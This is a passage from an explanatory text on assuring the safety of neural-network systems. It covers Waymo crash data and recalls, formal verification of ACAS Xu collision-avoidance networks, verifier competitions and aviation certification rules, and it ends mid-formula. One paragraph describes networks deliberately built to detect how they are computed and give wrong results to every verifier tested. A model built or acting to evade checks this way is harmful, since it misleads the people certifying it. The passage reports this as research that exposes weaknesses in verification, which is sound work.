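Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths on US roads. The rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so the required distance is

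N = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would increase the distance required. If the cars were about as safe as people, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the equivalent distance without an injury is only about 4 million miles.

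The calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that the test miles resemble future driving. Developers change their software often, and a new version can introduce faults that earlier testing could not have revealed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, the safety researcher Phil Koopman called the RAND study dated because others have since explored the limits of such calculations. He treats those limits as reasons to doubt a conclusion that the cars are acceptably safe.

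### Waymo's crashes and recalls

A peer-reviewed study covered 56 million miles driven without a human driver by cars from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* (2025) reports the study's finding that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes involving injured pedestrians.

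Waymo (2026) has since published its own figures for more than 270 million miles in five US cities through June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of who was at fault. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies a drop from about 1,030 to about 185.

In figures up to March, Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 50. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 82% to 99%, which is still a large improvement if the human benchmark is right. Deaths are too rare for a similar conclusion, because even at the US average rate there would be only about three in 270 million miles.

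Waymo says the benchmark describes human driving on surface streets in the same areas. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. The results are strong evidence about those roads but much weaker evidence about freeways or unfamiliar towns.

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 through a software update.

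The system had detected that the cars should stop. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the recall documents, which describe how Waymo designed the system not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was waiting, the system could classify it as being in the bus's way and drive it on to clear the road. As in Tempe, a reasonable aim produced dangerous behaviour in a situation that the designers had not handled properly.

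On 9 November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

Other recalls concern roads that a car should not enter. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but didn't stop. This led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes another recall, of 3,871 vehicles, after cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways at least 13 times.

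That problem persisted, and in November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of such incidents. The company then stopped using freeways across the US. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo could not yet fix but said had caused no collisions. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

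NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a parked SUV. Waymo says the car detected the child at once and braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. If that is correct, the crash counts against Waymo in the statistics even though the car reacted better than an attentive person would have.

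### One network or several parts

Uber's modular system had separate parts to classify objects, predict their paths and plan the car's movements. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network to turn sensor data into a path or steering and braking commands. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software towards this design in 2024, and the British company Wayve also uses it.

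The Tempe crash illustrates the argument for end-to-end systems. The sensors recorded a series of positions leading across the road, but a written rule discarded them before the planner could use them. A network trained as a whole could learn to slow down for anything moving into the car's path, whatever its label, even if no engineer had thought of pedestrians crossing between junctions. Modular systems pass on only the information someone decided the next part would need, while end-to-end training can keep anything that helps the car drive well.

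Recordings of ordinary driving contain few near-collisions, so a network trained on them may learn little about the situations that matter most. FourCastNet had a similar problem when its training data contained no strong cyclones. A network that copies human drivers can also pick up misleading cues. For instance, it may learn to brake when the car ahead brakes, but not for whatever made that car slow down.

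The same crash also shows what engineers could lose by using a single network that produces only steering and braking commands. Investigators could list the system's classification and prediction at each moment, identify the rules that led from one to the other, and say which rules were dangerous. With a single network, they would have known its inputs and outputs, but not why the car failed to brake. Uber could change its rule about earlier positions directly, whereas the developers of an end-to-end network would have to retrain and retest it.

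Developers can keep some of both advantages by training the parts together while having the network output the objects it detects and the paths it predicts. These outputs help investigators only if they reflect what the network used to decide. Another option is to keep a separate emergency braking system. Its task is much narrower than driving, so engineers can specify and test it more thoroughly. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

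## Replacing an aircraft collision-avoidance table with a network

Collision avoidance between aircraft is a narrower task than driving, and engineers had a conventional program for it before they tried a network. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It is a generation newer than TCAS, the system all large commercial aircraft must carry.

ACAS Xu has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until both are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

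The conventional version looks up the advisory in a table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe a version with one table for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 ≈ 90 million

combinations of the other six inputs. For every combination, the designers calculated the expected cost of each advisory in advance, weighing the risk of a collision against unnecessary alerts. In flight, the program rounds its inputs to the nearest combination and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

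*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up over 2 GB, which raised concerns because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore trained 45 networks to imitate it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the altitudes meet. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and five outputs, which score the advisories. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB. They sometimes did better than the table because their scores vary smoothly between its entries.

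This smoothness also makes networks harder to check. A program can check every entry in a table, but a network also accepts all the values between those entries. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory in an encounter they did not include.

### Proving a bound by splitting into cases

Take a network with two units,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

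and suppose the specification requires that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method works out a range for each unit. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because both units could output 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at once.

Splitting on the sign of x gives a better bound:

- If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
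- If x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x, which is at most 1.

The two cases cover every permitted x, so this is a proof. Within each case, each unit stays either on or off, so the network is a single weighted sum, and standard methods can find its largest value.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network. Many combinations can't occur, just as the two units above can't both be on, but a verifier has to determine which ones.

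Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input satisfies given linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. There is therefore probably no fast method that works for every network, because such a method would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast solution.

Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. Such a formula consists of clauses like "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one unit can evaluate a clause:

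1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

The result for a clause is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results, so with m clauses its output can reach m only if the formula has a solution. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but hard to find one or show that none exists.

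### How Reluplex delays splitting

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, searches for an input that violates the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The simplex method starts with values outside their permitted limits and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

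Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the same two-unit network. They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can make y at least 0.5:

1. All values start at 0. This is too low for y, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two units' outputs, it sets the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit's input is still 0, which does not match its output, so it sets the input to 0.5.
4. The first unit's input is x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, so everything is consistent.

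Reluplex has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting. If the question were whether y can reach 1.5, the repairs would never succeed. Reluplex splits on a unit after repairing it five times. Suppose it first assumes that x is at least 0. The second unit must then be off, so y can't exceed 1, which rules out this case. One split has fixed both units as on or off. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to fix all the others.

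Katz and colleagues also tried five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about these networks. The best answered three within four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that the advisories should have. Each time in the table is the total for the runs that gave an answer.

| Situation and required advisory | Result | Hours |
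|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" scores better than a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" is never the worst option | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear" | Proved for 42 | 8 |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
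| Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 | 5 |
| Intruder far away (two versions): "clear" | Proved for 1 each | 50 and 5.5 |
| Intruder near, previous advisory weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | No answer for 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: "clear" or weak left | Refuted for 1 | 11 |

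The 35 refutations were harmless. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A later review judged this acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. The refutation in the last row exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also revealed. The developers intended to retrain the network.

Reluplex can also check whether small changes to an input alter the advisory. For three of the five inputs that Katz and colleagues picked, it proved that no change of up to 0.1 did so. For the other two, a change of at most 0.05 was enough to alter the advisory. One of these proofs took four hours, and proofs covering all inputs at once succeeded only on small networks.

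### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Even if all ten properties held, the aircraft could still collide. The property about an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for one aircraft and 960 for the other. The aircraft are almost head-on, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet, so even the right advisory would come much too late to prevent a collision.

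Whether the aircraft collide depends on a whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond:

s(t + 1) = F(s(t), N(s(t))).

Here s is the state of the encounter (including the previous advisory), N is the network's choice, and F is one second of flight. The ten properties concern only N.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed N and F together. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

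Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, so that it had only a finite number of possible inputs. They divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each. A program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the network would have given the advisory needed for that movement. It repeated this until no states were left, which meant the group was unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, it had found a complete encounter that ended in a near-collision.

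The search usually found a near-collision within a minute, and the aircraft also came too close when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get away in time. A longer range might fix this. In another, more worrying encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, so the input for its direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees although the situation had hardly changed. Bak and Tran regard this jump as a likely cause.

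Random simulation is much worse at finding such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 near-collisions on average. With one aircraft climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, 150 million encounters contained about seven. The aircraft's own speed never exceeded 343 feet per second in those seven, whereas the backward search found a case at 964. As with KataGo, good average performance was a poor guide to the worst case. A system can also reduce the total number of collisions while causing some that would not have happened without it.

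These results apply to early prototype networks, and they do not show whether the original table would have avoided the same near-collisions. Bak and Tran did prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it holds only for the version that rounds its inputs, which developers could build. The proof also checks the distance only once per second, so two fast aircraft could pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could close this gap.

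Earlier researchers had proved a simpler system related to ACAS Xu safe for a single pair of speeds, using a method that can account for sensor errors and pilot delay. The proof took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method took about a minute for the same speeds on larger networks, but it does not account for sensor errors or pilot delay.

Another approach is to look for a set S of states such that every state in S is safe and the next state is always in S too. A system that starts in S then stays safe for any length of time, by the same kind of reasoning that proves insertion sort correct for lists of any length. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems in which a trained network defines S and the verifier must check both properties over the entire range of states.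 The systems are small, with states described by two to six numbers. In a related problem about a drone, the proof uses a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so it applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

### Compressing the table without changing it

Boniol and colleagues found a way to shrink the table without changing any advisory, using binary decision diagrams, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. A full tree of tests for "(x and y) or (y and z)" has seven branching points. A diagram that checks y first needs only three, because the answer is false whenever y is false. If y is true, the diagram checks x, and it checks z only if x is false. The diagram also stores identical parts only once.

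To apply this to ACAS Xu, they wrote the six inputs as 30 binary digits, using a code in which neighbouring values differ in a single digit. Neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the diagram are identical. For one table, automatically reordering the questions cut the number of branching points from 902,180 to 483,638.

| | Table | Networks | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
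| Memory for each previous advisory | 944 MB | 0.5 MB | 1.8–2.8 MB |
| Average time on a desktop computer | 123 µs | 1.6 µs | 0.5 µs |
| Longest time on a desktop computer | 8.0 ms | 3.0 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Average time on four small onboard computers | Did not fit | 72–514 µs | 3–7 µs |
| Agreement with the table where it gives "clear" | – | 92–99% | 100% |
| Agreement with the table where it gives a turn | – | 57–70% | 100% |

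The memory comparison is unfair to the table because the table also stores a score for every advisory. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a fairer figure would be about 94 MB. On a programmable chip, the diagram took at most 2.2 µs. The maximum matters because a safety system has to meet its deadline every time.

Boniol and colleagues tested five of the networks and found that they do worst where a turn is needed. These situations are rarer in the table, and the boundaries between advisories are more complicated there. The agreement figures may exaggerate the danger, however, since advising a weak turn instead of a strong one in the same direction presumably counts as a disagreement. The tables also have ten values for the time until the altitudes meet, while the networks cover nine, so the networks may have been trained on a different version of the tables. Some developers keep parts of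 the table for situations in which a network is unreliable, but this raises the memory required to at least 65 MB.

A diagram makes a property easy to check. A program combines the diagram with the property's conditions and a wrong advisory, and tests whether any situation satisfies all three. Boniol and colleagues used this test to show that the table satisfies the last property listed above, which concerns large vertical separation after a weak left turn. The network's violation of that property therefore probably came from imitating the table imperfectly.

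Boniol and colleagues also report that four of the ten properties fail on at least one of the original tables. This is less alarming than it sounds, because two of the four fail only for previous advisories to which Katz and colleagues had not applied them. The other two concern scores, which the diagrams don't contain, so Boniol and colleagues cannot have tested them in exactly their original form.

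The missing scores are also the diagrams' main limitation. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu has to combine the scores for each advisory, so the diagrams work only for one intruder. They also reproduce any bad advice in the table. Written as a program, the five diagrams take about 1.5 million lines of C, which nobody could follow by reading. Conventional software can therefore be opaque too, but Boniol and colleagues could compare this program with the table at every entry.

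### How large a network tools can verify

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. In 2025, the annual competition VNN-COMP allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property. MathWorks now includes a tutorial, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, in a commercial software package.

The winner in 2025, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit with a linear function of the input instead of a fixed range. For x between −1 and 1,

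ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two gives y ≤ 1, the bound that previously needed two cases. The x terms cancel because linear bounds express the units in terms of the same input. When such bounds are too loose, the verifier splits on a unit and calculates new bounds. Choosing the right unit saves a lot of computation, and Davis (2026) reports consistent speed-ups from examining the effects of a split before making it.

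The 2025 competition included networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for small images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

The tools attempted networks of these sizes but did not solve every problem. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so most units cannot switch between on and off. An ACAS Xu property can cover a wide range of distances and speeds, but for image classifiers the verifier examines only tiny changes to one picture at a time.

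Transformers are especially hard to verify because attention multiplies activations by each other, so splitting the problem into cases where each unit is on or off no longer makes the network linear. The networks in the transformer problems had to have just two or three layers and a replacement for a standard component, and they classify only about 60% of a common set of small pictures correctly. Proofs of this kind are far out of reach for large language models because they have billions of weights.

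### Mistakes by the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2025, the organisers counted 5 results from NeuralSAT, which came second, and 2 from CORA as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had none. SobolBox had 55, but it relies on sampling, and its developer does not claim that its positive results are proofs.

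These counts depend on rounding, because some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed violating a property by up to a millionth, NeuralSAT's count rose to 17 and CORA's to 20, because more claims of proof conflicted with a counterexample.

The right answer to a hard verification problem is usually unknown, so researchers have built problems whose answers they know. One set turns logical formulas with known answers into networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. Another, SoundnessBench, contains violations that standard search methods have trouble finding. In the 2025 version every property was false, so any claim to have proved one pointed to a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes an extended version with a second type of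 network.

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a slightly different network from the one on the aircraft. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use such differences to detect the order and precision of the calculations and change their behaviour to match. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. An ordinary network is unlikely to behave this way, but a supplier could deliberately build one that does.

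One response is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such problems. The most successful verifier solved 371, and 3% of the verdicts across all the tools were wrong. Another response is to make verifiers produce proofs that a small, separate program can check, as Rocq does for mathematical proofs. Kaulen and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition.

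### Deciding what to prove

ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify because the five inputs to each network are physical quantities, so an engineer can write down what "near and approaching from the left" means. Even so, one of the ten properties was wrong for 35 networks.

No such description exists for a photograph of a car ahead. One VNN-COMP problem instead uses a second network to generate pictures from a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the first network's distance estimate is close to the true distance for every picture in the permitted range. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these look like real roads.

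A similar difficulty arises in another set of verification problems, which concerns text filters that should recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The problems' designers generated rephrasings of a question, used a language model to convert each into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier has to show that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But rephrasings the designers did not think of may lie outside the box, and some points inside it may correspond to no sentence or to one with a different meaning.

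## Certifying a trained network for use in aircraft

The proofs about ACAS Xu covered particular properties of small networks, but to install software in an airliner, a manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the whole program is fit for its task. The main standard for this is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and US and European regulators accept.

### Tracing code to requirements

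DO-178C has five levels, and the worst possible effect of a failure determines which one applies:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | Both outcomes of every decision |
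| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | No set coverage |
| E | None | – | – |

The failure rates come from separate rules for large aircraft and apply to a whole function, including its hardware.

At levels A to C, engineers write down what the software must do, refine these requirements until a programmer can write code from them, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers may deploy only if the pilot has pulled a lever and at least one main wheel is on the ground. The code contains one decision with three conditions:

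deploy = lever AND (left wheel OR right wheel).

At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Lever pulled | Left wheel down | Right wheel down | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheel. The result changes within each pair. Trying all combinations would take eight tests, and the saving grows quickly with the number of conditions.

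Engineers derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. This can expose behaviour that no requirement calls for. If a programmer had added "OR maintenance mode" to the decision, no test based on the requirement would switch that mode on. The coverage report would show an unexercised condition, and someone would have to justify or remove it.

### Why coverage says little about a network

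The code that runs a network layer is very short. Apart from the checks that end the loops, it contains one decision with one condition, which is whether a unit's weighted sum is negative. A single input that switches some units on and others off therefore exercises all of this code, however many weights the network has.

An input that gives full code coverage of a network would almost certainly still do so if someone replaced every weight with a random number. Tests of the network's answers would fail, but coverage is supposed to reveal what those tests miss. Unwanted behaviour in a network comes from the same multiplications as the wanted behaviour, not from lines of code that the tests never ran.

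Engineers could treat every unit as a condition and require tests that switch each one on and off. This is easy to achieve but leaves almost all combinations untested, even in networks as small as those for ACAS Xu. Engineers could also make each weight a requirement, for instance that weight 4,017 must equal 0.218. The code would then trace to a requirement on paper, but nobody could explain how that number helps the aircraft avoid a collision.

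*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE of the standard they are drafting for machine learning, identifies the same gap. People design conventional code for other people to read and can trace it to a function, whereas the detailed design of a trained model is produced by a machine, and people can neither understand it directly nor trace it to what the aircraft needs.

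### NASA's experiments with an F-15

NASA faced this problem in 1999, when it flew a neural network on a modified F-15 fighter, in work that became its Intelligent Flight Control System programme. The long-term aim was to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. Engineers trained the first network on the ground to estimate how the aircraft responds to its controls, and kept its weights fixed in flight. A later version adjusted its weights during flight and added corrections to the control commands whenever the aircraft responded differently from a reference model.

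To test the later version, the engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two movable halves of the horizontal tail. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that the adapting network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response but also produced a tendency towards oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

Engineers can at least test a fixed network on the ground in the same way as any complicated formula, but a network that learns in flight keeps changing its weights after it has passed those tests. Stephen Jacklin, Johann Schumann and colleagues at NASA concluded in 2005 that such systems would need reliable methods to guarantee that learning settles quickly enough and remains stable. For the test flights, the engineers instead limited the size of the network's corrections and let the pilot switch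 it off and return to conventional control. Current certification proposals mostly avoid the problem by covering only networks that stop learning before they fly.

### A failure rate of one in a billion

It might seem that enough testing could replace the missing trace from requirements to code. By the 3/N rule used for self-driving cars, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes

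N = 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion flight hours

without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years, and changing the software would start the count again. Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA made this argument in 1993 about life-critical software of every kind. Simulators run faster than aircraft, but then the result depends on whether the simulator produces the rare situations that matter, in the right proportions.

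Conventional software can't pass such a test either, and DO-178C does not require a measured failure rate for software. Confidence comes from reviewed requirements, readable code, traceable tests and decades of experience with programs developed this way. A network provides much less of that evidence, so its certification has to rely more on tests, even though tests are less able to show that a network is safe than that conventional software is.

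Redundancy helps much less when systems share failures. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one system's failures also affect the other, both fail about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate level A allows. Networks trained on similar data are likely to share failures, since the same altered photographs fooled several image classifiers.

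The Level C failure rate is far easier to demonstrate. Showing a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred aircraft could fly in about four months.

### What regulators propose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE are all working on the problem. None of them had a finished set of rules for networks by late 2026:

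| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Draft guidance, published 3 June 2026 |
| FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024 as a plan, without binding requirements |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Still a draft in late October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December |

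EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which extends checks on requirements and code to the data and the training. The developer first defines the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a camera system that detects other aircraft, these might include the time of day, visibility, altitude, background and closing speed. The developer then collects and labels data that represent those conditions, trains the network, and tests it on data not used in training. After converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer, the developer tests it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

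It is hard to collect data that represent all the operating conditions. Six factors with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and a random collection of flights will contain many pictures of some and none of others. Even if the data include every combination, the developer may have left out a factor that matters.

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, adds that developers should show how the network copes with abnormal conditions, and that its performance must be monitored for decline after installation. It accepts that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough. Its standard for explanations depends on how the system is used. Pilots, operators and authorities need to understand the system's purpose, its limits and what its outputs mean. Nobody has to be able to interpret the network's weights,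 so an opaque network could meet this standard.

Some engineers doubt that anyone can meet all of the requirements. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, a 2025 paper on EASA's learning assurance process, cites criticism that developers can check some of its objectives only by experiment and others not at all. Objectives that require claims about how a network will behave on all unseen data probably have this problem, since a high score on a random test set did not predict how networks would handle new SCAN commands.

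The November proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. The newer concept paper, which is only draft guidance, also covers reinforcement learning (learning from rewards, as KataGo does), symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a person present.

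The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is less specific. The FAA's *AI Work Progress in Air Safety* (2024) lists principles that include using existing regulation as far as possible, proceeding step by step and avoiding personification. The roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing. Weitering (2024) points out in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA roadmap sets no dates, whereas EASA's anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

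ARP6983 / ED-324 is meant to provide the detailed method. The draft of August 2025 covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only models that don't change in service. Developers also can't use it for a system that a hazard assessment puts above level C. The ACAS Xu networks would meet the first two conditions, since they learned from a table's advisories and then stayed fixed, but a developer could use the standard for them only if a wrong advisory counted as no worse than a major failure.

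Under the draft, engineers group each model and the code that prepares its data into a unit with defined boundaries, then set requirements for the unit's performance and data. Conventional standards still apply to everything outside the unit. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as reaching performance thresholds with an accepted error rate, but they also say that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model makes few enough mistakes, which is a much weaker claim than a programmer makes about the thrust reverser code.

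The first issue does not cover cybersecurity or human factors, and reinforcement learning is deferred to the second. The schedule has also slipped. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists dates in 2027 for the supporting material and worked examples.

### What has reached the cockpit

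The system closest to approval is PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that warns pilots of gliders, birds and other traffic. Conventional traffic systems depend on signals from the other aircraft, but many gliders don't send any. A network can find a glider that covers only a few pixels, and nobody has written a conventional program that does this as well.

AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported in October 2025 that no regulator had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. PilotEye had passed two of its four audits. Daedalean trains the network on the ground and then fixes its weights, so the same input always produces the same output, behaviour that chief executive Bas Gouverneur calls deterministic. Repeatability makes faults easier to investigate, but no one can infer from it how the network will respond to an image it has never received.

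AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking level C approval from both EASA and the FAA, then expected by the end of the year. EASA's AI programme manager later suggested that a traffic detection system might be ready early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA's summary of its work for September 2026 covers guidance, research and proposed rules but mentions no certified product, so the first approval had probably not happened by then. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected traffic detection to come after another early candidate, software that warns pilots when they are about to run off the end of a runway.

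### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

Another approach, called runtime assurance, verifies the software around the network instead of the network itself. A monitor switches to a simple backup controller when the aircraft is about to leave the region in which the backup can keep it safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this kind of design for conventional software in 2001. His example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the proven control laws of the 747.

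Suppose a network flies an aircraft near the ground, and the backup is a pull-up. If the aircraft descends at speed v, the pull-up takes effect after t seconds and then slows the descent by a metres per second every second, the height it needs is

H = v · t + v²/(2a) + m,

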